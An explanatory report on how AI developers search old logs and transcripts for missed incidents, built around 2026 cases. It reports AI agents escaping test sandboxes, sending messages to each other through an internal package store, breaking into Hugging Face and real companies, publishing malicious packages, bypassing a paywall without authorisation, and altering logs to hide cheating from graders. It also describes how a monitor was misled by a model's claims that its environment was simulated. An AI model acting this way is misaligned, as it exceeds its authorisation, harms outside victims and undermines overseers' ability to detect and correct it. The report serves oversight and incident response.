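# Searching past logs for undetected AI incidents and sharing incident reports between developers

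## What a retrospective log audit is and how incidents go unnoticed

AI developers keep records of what their models do in training, in tests and in use by customers. A retrospective log audit is a search of older records for incidents that earlier checks missed or did not cover. In July 2026, one such audit found break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to start searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents on 23 July. Within a day, it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic published the cases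 on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The three cases came from six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. A person browsing the logs would be very unlikely to find runs that rare.

### The terms

Here, a log is any stored record of a system's activity, such as network traffic, the tools a model called or the text it produced. A transcript is a log of a single model run that records its instructions, reasoning, actions and results step by step. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it acts, though this reasoning may not reflect everything that drives the action.

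An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorisation. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes events of October 2026 in which agents in another company's test probed the research group's site and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. Judged by harm alone, this was a near miss. If nobody had authorised the agents to probe the site, it was also an incident. A count of incidents therefore depends on whether it includes unauthorised actions that caused no harm.

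A retrospective audit differs from a developer's other checks on its models mainly in timing. Real-time monitoring checks a run while it happens, early enough to stop it. Offline monitoring is routine automated checking of transcripts soon after runs end, which is too late to stop those runs but can stop the next one. A retrospective audit goes back over records that may be months old, often because someone has just learned of a kind of incident that no earlier check was built to catch. An incident such as a break-in is over by then, but the developer can still warn the victims, who can replace stolen passwords, and close the security gap that let the model out.

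### Why cyber tests run without the usual safeguards

Anthropic's three cases all arose in capture-the-flag tests. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario and hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine on the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag. The tester doesn't prescribe a method, because the test is meant to show which methods the model can find for itself. OpenAI's models were working on a related test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software.

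Developers normally train these models to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers (separate programs that detect and block such requests), and monitor customers' use for misuse. They remove much of this protection in capability tests, because a model that refuses to attack, or is blocked partway through, doesn't show what it could do. Developers need to know that before release to decide how strong the safeguards should be. OpenAI ran its models with reduced refusals and without the classifiers it uses in its products. Anthropic left out the classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring but kept the models' safety training.

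So the main safeguard is the sandbox, the closed environment in which the test runs. Anthropic says the arrangement is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It also makes the records harder to search later, because ordinary monitoring does not cover the runs in which a model is freest to attack. The transcripts of those runs are full of attacks by design, and an attack on a real company can look, line by line, like an attack on an invented one.

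### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's August technical report is the fullest account of what happened before 21 July. It describes a long series of signals, several of which someone at the company saw at the time.

The incident began during training, well before the July tests. On 8 May an agent (a model equipped with tools so that it can act over many steps) was working on a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. It looked for a way out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages and one of the few services open to it. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file behind. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it needed. Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own, turning the store into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May agents had used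 a flaw in the store to reach the internet, helped in part by what others had posted. Around the same time an internal team observed both the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access.

A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the store. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders correctly traced it to the test and the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

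The activity continued until its volume knocked the store out late on 4 July. This time the responders found that someone or something had compromised the store at administrator level. They took it offline, blocked the flaws they had identified and started a rebuilt version, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed at that point that it had fixed the problem. But on 8 July agents were back on the internet through a different flaw, and they had built a new message board.

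Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for solutions to the ExploitGym tasks. Many of these tasks may have been impossible. No model has solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's software and used login credentials that people had left exposed online to run commands on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.

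Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The investigation that connected the intrusion to OpenAI began only on 19 July, after a new alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own network. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in.

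Ten weeks had passed since the first note on the message board. The delay also allowed further harm inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the store and used it to make themselves administrators again. A late search can therefore still prevent further harm if it finds what an intruder left behind before anyone else does.

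Public understanding of what OpenAI had known also changed as more information came out. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, which drew on a conference talk by OpenAI staff in early August, described the company as oblivious for most of the two months before the attack. The technical report then revealed that a team had seen the activity in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The public still depends on OpenAI's account of May, because the outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covered only 26 June to 13 July.

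### How incidents go unnoticed

The simplest reason incidents go unnoticed is that nobody reads the logs. In one of Anthropic's three cases, a Claude model attacked the same company in four separate runs, and in each run it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real. Nobody noticed this evidence until the July review. Anthropic accepts that both it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought for years, but it had concentrated on its own staff's use of models for coding and paid less attention to training and test runs. It now estimates that its expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate may well be right, but OpenAI was assessing its own system and already knew what to look for.

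OpenAI executives may have known about the gap. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces *New York Times* reporting that two employees had written to top executives about inadequate monitoring of models during tests. According to the newspaper, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to meet the release schedule. The *Times* viewed messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no security protocols in response is based on the workers' account.

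Sometimes people read an alert but interpret it too narrowly. OpenAI's responders in June identified the source, and those in July recognised a serious compromise and reported the flaw to the software's maker, but they repaired only the software. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not at that time see the significance of agents passing messages to one another. Port scanning and a crashed server have familiar remedies, and a team that has applied them has little reason to keep the case open. Suspicious traffic from a hacking test would also understandably cause less alarm than the same traffic from anywhere else.

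A third reason incidents go unnoticed is that people assume the test environment is sealed off from the internet. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. The environment belonged to Irregular, an Israeli security company that builds and runs such tests. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error in setting up the isolation, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the connection until the review. People who are sure that a test is closed have no reason to check whether a target is real, and in one scenario the invented company happened to share its name with a real website.

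The model's own reasoning can reinforce the mistake. In another case, a Claude model noted that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet it was using were real. It then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. A reviewer who also believed the test was sealed off from the internet could have read that reasoning and seen nothing wrong with it.

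Victims often miss the activity too, or see it and misjudge it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. Simon Willison, a programmer who reconstructed the agents' activity on a dormant German wiki for developers, found that a moderator had removed their early posts as spam on 2 June. Starting two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in roughly a week. Even Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, could not tell whose agents were responsible. Many organisations may have something to learn from a developer's records. OpenAI's wider review had led it to alert more than 100 groups by 2 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

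These failures compound one another. At Anthropic, nobody read the transcripts, everybody trusted the sandbox, and no victim complained, so a deliberate search was almost the only way to discover the break-ins.

### Undetected, or known and not disclosed

An outsider cannot tell whether a developer has missed an incident or found it and not disclosed it. Searching old logs can uncover missed incidents, but it does not make developers disclose the ones they find. That depends on rules about who must report incidents to whom.

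The tests run by Irregular show how long companies can know about an incident before the public does. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came from a single issue, and that it told all four companies in late July. The companies disclosed separately, and Google was last, in September. Anthropic's account differs in saying that it notified Irregular, on 27 July. In either account, companies knew about some of these incidents for weeks while the public could not distinguish them from incidents nobody had found. Representative Pat Ryan also complained, according to Fortune (2026), that OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague wrote after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases.

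OpenAI's May sightings fit neither description well. One team knew about them, but the people who could have ordered a wider response apparently did not understand what the team had seen. Auditors who read only model transcripts would mistake such an incident for a new discovery. To learn that colleagues had already spotted it, they would also have to search old alerts and staff messages.

### The comparison with ordinary computer security

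Security teams have long done something similar, called threat hunting, in which they search their own network's records on the assumption that an intruder may already have evaded the alarms. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout compares the AI incidents to the old problem of a firewall rule that blocks one route while a forgotten connection leaves another open.

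The comparison holds for the broken containment, but the search itself differs. A threat hunter usually works from the victim's side and has to infer the intruder's goal from the traces it left. An AI developer searching its own logs sees the event from the attacker's side. If it kept the records, it can read the AI's commands, their results and often the written reasoning behind them.

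## What developers record, what they keep and what is missing

An audit can find an incident only if some system recorded it and the developer still has the record. In July, Anthropic could find its April break-in because it had kept the transcripts. Many other records would not have lasted that long, and some of what models do is never logged.

### What each kind of record can prove

A transcript that includes the chain of thought is usually the most informative record, because it shows both the model's actions and the reasoning it wrote before them. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of an incident into three groups: choices the developer made in building the system, conditions in the agent's surroundings (such as a web page with hidden instructions), and errors in how the agent handled its task. They count reasoning traces and records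 of the model's actions among the few materials that can help explain all three.

Written reasoning is much better evidence that a model noticed something than that it didn't. Claude may recognise that a target is a real company without writing it down, because written reasoning can leave things out. Training can make this worse. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought away from the scoring process in training, but has repeatedly exposed it by accident. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page risk assessment that Anthropic published in August 2026, quotes the company's estimates of this exposure for five recent sets of models. The estimates range from 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. On thezvi's reading,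 Anthropic believes the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. An auditor should therefore search that model's actions as well as its reasoning.

A customer's copy of a transcript may also lack the model's full reasoning, the part an auditor would most want to read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) explains that since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default given users a summary of the reasoning instead, to make it harder for others to train their own models on it.

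Tool-call logs record the commands a model issued and the results it got back. They can prove that the model attempted something, and often that it succeeded, but they don't show what happens beyond the machine it was using. For example, a transcript will show the upload of a malicious software package but may not show which computers later installed it. Logs can also be incomplete about the session itself. If an agent uses a web browser and its log consists of screenshots, the log may not show which terms somebody accepted in an earlier session.

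Network logs don't depend on what the model wrote or what its testers believed. A single connection to an outside address shows that a supposedly sealed test was not sealed. But these logs mostly record addresses, times and data volumes. Encryption usually hides the content, so an auditor needs the transcript to tell a harmless download from an attack.

The configuration of the test environment shows whether a route to the internet was open, which model was running and which safeguards the tester had removed, but not whether the model used the route. Configurations also change, so investigators need dated copies to tell which settings were in force during an incident. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues want developers to log changes to each system, along with details such as the exact model version and the random seed, so that investigators can rerun the episode.

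Account and billing records tie activity to a customer, an employee or an access key. Even if the developer has kept none of the conversation, billing data can show that somebody used a model heavily on a given night, but not what they used it for. A key also doesn't identify the person using it, so an auditor who trusts the name on a key could blame the wrong person. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and were using models outside their assigned work.

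### Logs from tests, training, staff and customers

The same kinds of record turn up in four places, and a developer treats them very differently depending on where they came from.

Anthropic searched test logs in July. Before then, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It names tests run by third parties as the largest omission. Anthropic could later search the unsampled transcripts because they still existed, but it is less clear how far back they go. In a follow-up letter from the US Congress, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test its 141,006 runs cover.

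Training also produces records, including conversations that paid contractors hold with models to give the developer feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's contractors had about 133 million such exchanges over eleven months. Anthropic still had the transcripts when it reviewed them, so at least some training records last for about a year.

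Anthropic runs automated monitors on its staff's internal use soon after the event, but coverage is very uneven. According to rud.is, one monitor covers every response with extended reasoning from the most common agent software. Another checks the prompt and response for 25% of potentially consequential tool calls from common coding agents. It also covers 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use and, inconsistently, roughly 0.02% of everything else. About 50 runs a week go to a human reviewer.

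Those rates matter a great deal for catching an incident soon after it happens, but a retrospective audit depends more on whether Anthropic stored the traffic the monitors skipped. The passages that thezvi quotes are fairly reassuring on this point, because they say Anthropic logs most of the non-coding use that it excludes from monitoring. Its stated goal is to keep logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them, which it calls "eyes on everything". It plans to get there by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research.

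| Logs from | Volume | How long they last | Who can search them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review | At least three months; the full period is unclear | The developer, or the outside evaluator that ran the test |
| Training | About 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's contractors alone | At least some last about a year | The developer |
| Staff use | Unclear | Unclear; some use leaves no log | The developer |
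| Customer use | Unclear | Often 30 days, or nothing under some contracts | The developer, or only the customer |

The last row is the weakest. Customers are also the group whose activity a developer controls least.

### What developers should keep for investigators

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* contains a fairly complete list of what a developer ought to keep. Its authors wrote it in 2025 with deployed agents in mind, before the summer's break-ins, and they separate what belongs in every incident report from what a developer should hold back until an investigator asks. A report would contain the model version, the tools involved and an edited log without personal information. Behind it, the developer would keep:

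- complete inputs and outputs for the model and for every other component, including filters and the software that connects the model to its tools, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers;
- training methods, evaluation results and a history of changes to each version;
- for each tool, what the agent tried to do with it, what came back, how the agent got access, and the state of the tool before, during and after.

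A record of recent updates would let an investigator see whether one of them caused the problem. Other records would cover facts that a transcript can miss, such as whether an agent used a password its user supplied or created an account for itself. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues also propose that developers give investigators secure access to the model itself. So far, outsiders have had to work with much less.

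They suggest keeping all this for a default period, which the developer extends if an incident needs investigation. That works for reported incidents but not for the ones a retrospective audit is meant to find, because nobody extends the life of a log when they don't know that anything is wrong. They also suggest keeping logs for longer wherever an incident is more likely or would be more serious, even if nobody has reported one, which suits these audits better. Their examples are agents that handle money, log in to users' accounts or read material about weapons. Cyber tests without safeguards clearly belong on that list too, and keeping their logs poses little privacy risk because nearly all of the data is the developer's own.

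### Gaps in the records

Activity that nobody logged is the hardest gap to fill afterwards. The August Risk Report describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged or monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but, as rud.is points out, it has no record to confirm this. A search of stored transcripts would have found nothing. At the time of the report, Anthropic's monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

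The contractor conversations are a milder case, although the numbers are far larger. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no reviewer received a suspicious conversation.

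Anthropic had lost the index but still had the transcripts, so it could do late what it should have done at the time. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent, looking for harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses and no clearly concerning misuse.

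That is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, though it depends on how well one model recognises such content. Anthropic also concluded that other gaps of the same sort have become more likely. Its previous Risk Report, in February, did not include the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and developers don't audit logs from systems they have left out. The company has since revised that report's rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

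OpenAI lost entries from the audit log that its business customers use to check administrative changes to their accounts, such as who created an access key or added a user. In November 2025 it split one large service into several smaller ones and failed to carry over a setting that one of them needed to publish these events. OpenAI says it missed the problem because a second, unrelated fault had disrupted its monitoring and it had no alarm for a fall in the number of events. The log went on losing entries until 19 February 2026, when customers complained. Engineers fixed the fault in a little over two hours.

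OpenAI could rebuild only part of the missing three months. The restored entries lack the field that identifies who made each change, including the user, the key and the IP address, and OpenAI says those details are lost. For several kinds of event, only the latest change survives. If an intruder had created a key in January, the restored log could show the customer that the key was created, but not who created it. If someone had raised a usage limit and later changed it back, the log would show only the second change. OpenAI advised customers to consult their own records instead.

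In other cases a complete record exists, but another organisation holds it. In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with live internet access, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of those actions. This was one of the most serious incidents, and AISI reported it on 4 August. On 14 August Anthropic published a Risk Report that revised its estimate of the danger from its own models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the company had still not reviewed the transcripts by then.

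Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor reasoning, actions and network activity throughout each run. As published on 31 August, these practices set no period for keeping the records and give Anthropic no right to search them later. They should include both a retention period and a right to search, because an evaluator that stops a bad run today may hold the only evidence of a kind of incident that nobody will recognise until next year.

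### Customer logs and privacy

In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' prompts and responses for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers zero data retention, under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

Anthropic and OpenAI began searching logs two to three months after the earliest events in the summer's incidents, so the first evidence would have been deleted under a 30-day retention limit.

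Anthropic nevertheless had trouble getting customers to accept even 30 days. By April 2026, it had finished an internal study of how different retention rules could improve its safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). In June it required 30-day retention for all traffic on its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses. Under the June terms, Anthropic would delete the data automatically after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required keeping it.

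Anthropic argued that serious misuse often can't be seen in a single request, which is a common and good reason to keep security logs. Someone planning a cyberattack can split it into many steps that each look innocent. Anthropic also reported attacks in which someone had taken over a customer's account and used it against the customer's own systems, and said it had caught several of these only by looking across many requests over time.

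Customers also have understandable reasons to object to data retention. In a forum thread by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one user pointed out that when a company uses a coding agent, "all traffic" means nearly its entire codebase. The same user distrusted the promise to delete data after 30 days in "almost all cases". Law firms and banks have even more reason to worry because they hold other people's confidential information.

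Developers can answer privacy concerns in several ways, some of which leave the data more useful for an audit than others. They can have software do nearly all the reading. The contractor review is a fair model, since Claude read everything and staff opened only 92 transcripts. Developers can also restrict what people may do with the data. In June Anthropic promised to log all human access and to use the data only for safety. A narrow search, for the address of a known victim or the name of a malicious package, exposes even fewer conversations, but someone has to know what to look for.

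Aggregate analysis protects privacy best but is the least useful to an auditor. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with outside research groups in which Claude answers fixed questions about a sample of conversations, and the pilot reports results only for groups above a minimum size. This is a sensible way to study how people use a model, but a poor way to find a break-in that occurs once in many thousands of runs, because the sample will probably miss it and the minimum group size would hide it anyway.

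Commercial pressure has since changed where some logs are kept. In August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes as a way to monitor for safety without retaining prompts and outputs. Anthropic changed course within weeks and began rolling out its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in late November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that business customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but can do so in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the data. If it finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the transcripts, and Anthropic gets an alert but no access to the related data. According to Pragya's *Anthropic data retention policy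 changed*, the June rule still applied to non-enterprise users of these models.

This is a real gain for privacy, and it should still catch the kinds of attack Anthropic already knows about. But the details go to the customer, who has a strong reason to investigate a hijacked account but may instead be the one misusing the model. And if Anthropic learns of a new kind of incident three months late, as it did in July, it will have to ask each customer to search records they were allowed to delete two months earlier. OpenAI is testing a stricter system called private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its computers process them.

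### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. These developers can audit their own training and tests, and any service they run themselves, but they get no logs from copies that other people run. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to keep logs, and someone using it for an attack has an obvious reason not to.

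Companies that rent out open models may hold logs, each under its own rules, and victims hold whatever their own systems recorded. Investigators may have only the victim's records to work with. Identifying the agents that broke into Hugging Face required OpenAI's own records, and such records may not exist for a model that an unknown person runs on their own computer.

rud.is complains that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users while open models such as GLM 5.3, which it considers equally capable, circulate freely. It offers no measurements for that comparison. But open models don't need to match the best closed ones to break into a poorly defended company, and no developer's audit will find the break-ins they carry out on other people's machines.

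## How millions of transcripts are searched

A developer that keeps its logs usually has far too many for people to read. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, and the runs in which Claude broke into real systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Its second search, a few weeks later, covered about 481 million transcripts.

A search of this size has five steps. The developer states the question, lists every log that could hold an answer, discards most of them with a filter that takes little compute, has a model read the rest, and has people confirm what the model flags. No later step can recover a transcript that an earlier one left out. Anthropic missed a break-in in July because nobody had put the transcript on the list of logs to search.

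### The four incidents in outline

The two searches found four incidents across seven runs. Anthropic disclosed the fourth in early September in a longer analysis of what its models had done.

| Model | Runs | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and downloaded its users' data | In the most aggressive run, the company's server stopped responding |
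| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took administrator control of an outside machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information | The model used up its computing budget |

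The Opus 4.6 case dates from January 2026, three months before any of the others. The model accidentally gave its target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It recognised this and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it explored its surroundings, found a way onto the internet and broke into a machine it took to be part of the exercise.

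### Stating the question

In July, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed, Anthropic looked for evidence that Claude had done the same. Whether a machine connected to an outside address is a narrow, factual question that is comparatively easy to settle. Asking whether the model had attacked anything would have been useless, since nearly every transcript of a hacking test contains an attack.

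But a narrow question misses other kinds of incidents. The OpenAI agents didn't need an internet connection to write the first notes on their message board, so a search for internet access would have missed those notes, even though they were the start of the most serious incident of the summer.

The question also has to suit the kind of log. In October Anthropic confirmed that Claude had obtained paid data from the US state of Georgia without paying. According to CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say*, staff were using Claude for a statistics project that needed public data. Claude learned from an archived copy of the state agency's website that a public dashboard issued access tokens (digital credentials for requesting data). It requested one without being told to and retrieved vote-related totals that the state normally sells. It did not access individual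 voter records or the registration system.

Claude was supposed to be online for that project, so a searcher could not identify the problem from signs of internet access. The searcher would have to ask whether anyone had authorised the particular step, which is harder for a model to judge. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* adds that Anthropic had disclosed several cases of this type on 9 October, some on websites of federal, state and local agencies. A month earlier, the company had reported that its search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. Both statements can be true because bypassing a fee is much milder than taking over a company's machine, and a search for severe incidents can leave many mild ones uncounted.

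A developer can also search the same logs for more than one kind of problem. In August, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal tests, looking both for models that had broken out of a sandbox and for sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden resources outside among the tests that ran inside its own sandbox tools. It also found several configuration errors that models had used, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. A search for break-ins alone would have missed these errors, which matter because a configuration error is how Claude got onto the internet in the four incidents.

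### Listing every log

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of the July review and had found its three incidents by the next day.

In its September account, Anthropic says it used an AI agent to find the relevant material in its July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed them only in August, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents. Anthropic then scanned them and found the January break-in.

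The July search therefore missed the January transcript because it wasn't on the list to be scanned. Anthropic doesn't describe any person or model reading the transcript in July and judging it harmless, and the scan picked it out once it was included. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the test came from Irregular, like the other three, and that the model used the same route to the internet as the internal research model had. By 24 July Anthropic knew that Irregular's environment was open to the internet. If it had then listed every run ever made in that environment, it would have had the January transcript to review within days.

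The way Anthropic drew up the list was also circular. The July review was meant to cover runs in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access, but identifying those runs required knowing which environments were connected, which Anthropic and Irregular had already gotten wrong.

Because of the omission, the July announcement gave April as the date of the earliest incidents instead of January. The organisation that the Opus 4.6 model had broken into also heard about the break-in later than the others, and its stolen credentials may have stayed valid in the meantime. Luckily, the transcript still existed after about seven months.

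METR and Redwood Research had a similar problem at OpenAI during their outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to METR (2026), its investigators had planned to spend two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, partly to clear up questions about how it had assembled the datasets. They returned again on 15 and 16 August, when OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts because they had pointed out that the earlier ones were incomplete.

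At both companies, the gap was discovered because an outsider needed the logs. Preparing a complete set for someone else is a different task from searching the logs already at hand. A developer could check for gaps without waiting for an investigator by taking an independent record, such as billing data or the schedule of its computing clusters, and confirming that every run on it has a transcript. This would reveal missing transcripts before anyone starts searching.

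Anthropic's second search was deliberately broad. It covered all transcripts from the company's Frontier Red Team (which tests its models for dangerous capabilities), many tests unrelated to hacking, the environments in which the company trains models, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Subagent logs are easy to forget, but if an agent delegates an attack to a helper, the agent's own transcript may contain little more than the instruction and a summary of the result. The search did not cover all tests unrelated to hacking, and it would not include records held only by an outside evaluator.

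The list should also point to copies that the model could not alter. OpenAI says in its technical report that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A developer that stored its only copy inside the test environment could be less confident that the copy was unaltered.

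### Filtering and what it saves

Anthropic first scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the open internet). It found such signs in 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This filter was a clear improvement on the July criterion because it used what was in the transcripts. It would flag a run that contained an outside address even if everyone believed the environment was sealed. The filter only has to select transcripts worth reading, so a match can be weak evidence. Web addresses appear throughout ordinary code and documentation, and a model may mention a site that it never contacts.

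The filter can also miss harmful transcripts. If a tool reports only that an upload succeeded, the transcript may show no address. An agent that reaches the internet through an internal service may leave mostly internal addresses. It therefore makes sense to set the filter loosely, because reading an extra harmless transcript costs little money and a harmful one that the filter discards will probably never be read.

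How much money depends on the length of the transcripts and the price of the model. Assume, purely for illustration, that a transcript averages 20,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and that a model reads a million tokens for 4 dollars. Each transcript then costs 8 cents:

| Transcripts read in full | Tokens | Cost under these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 (the July search) | 2.8 billion | About $11,300 |
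| 9.2 million (after the filter) | 184 billion | About $736,000 |
| 481 million (no filter) | 9.62 trillion | About $38.5 million |

The filter saves nearly 38 million dollars in this example, which could easily decide whether a company runs such a search at all.

The July figure is almost certainly too low, because hacking tests are long. The Mythos 5 run took 1,881 actions and filled the model's working memory twice, and each time the software had to condense the earlier part before the model could continue. If the July runs averaged a million tokens each, reading all of them would have cost about $564,000, which a company of Anthropic's size could still afford. So cost probably wasn't what stopped Anthropic from reading every relevant run in July. The reasons it gives are volume and haste.

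Long transcripts are another difficulty, because a reviewing model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. It may have to read a 30-hour run in pieces, and an action in one piece may look innocent unless it is read together with an instruction in another.

### When the transcript persuades the reader

Once a developer has found some incidents, it can use them to test its monitors. Anthropic tested whether the monitors it uses elsewhere would have caught what Claude did in the three July cases. The results are equally relevant to how a model should read old transcripts.

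The most relevant test was of Anthropic's offline monitor, in which Claude Opus 4.8 follows written instructions to review a transcript and a second filter checks what it flags. Anthropic built the monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also intends it to catch unusually reckless actions like these.

In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

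The other cases are evidence against hiding the reasoning from every reviewer. The monitor could see the reasoning when it flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack. It also caught the internal research model, though probably only because that model's chain of thought described the harm it was doing. The monitor did not flag the commands or the results in that run, and Anthropic suggests that the harm may have been hard to see from them.

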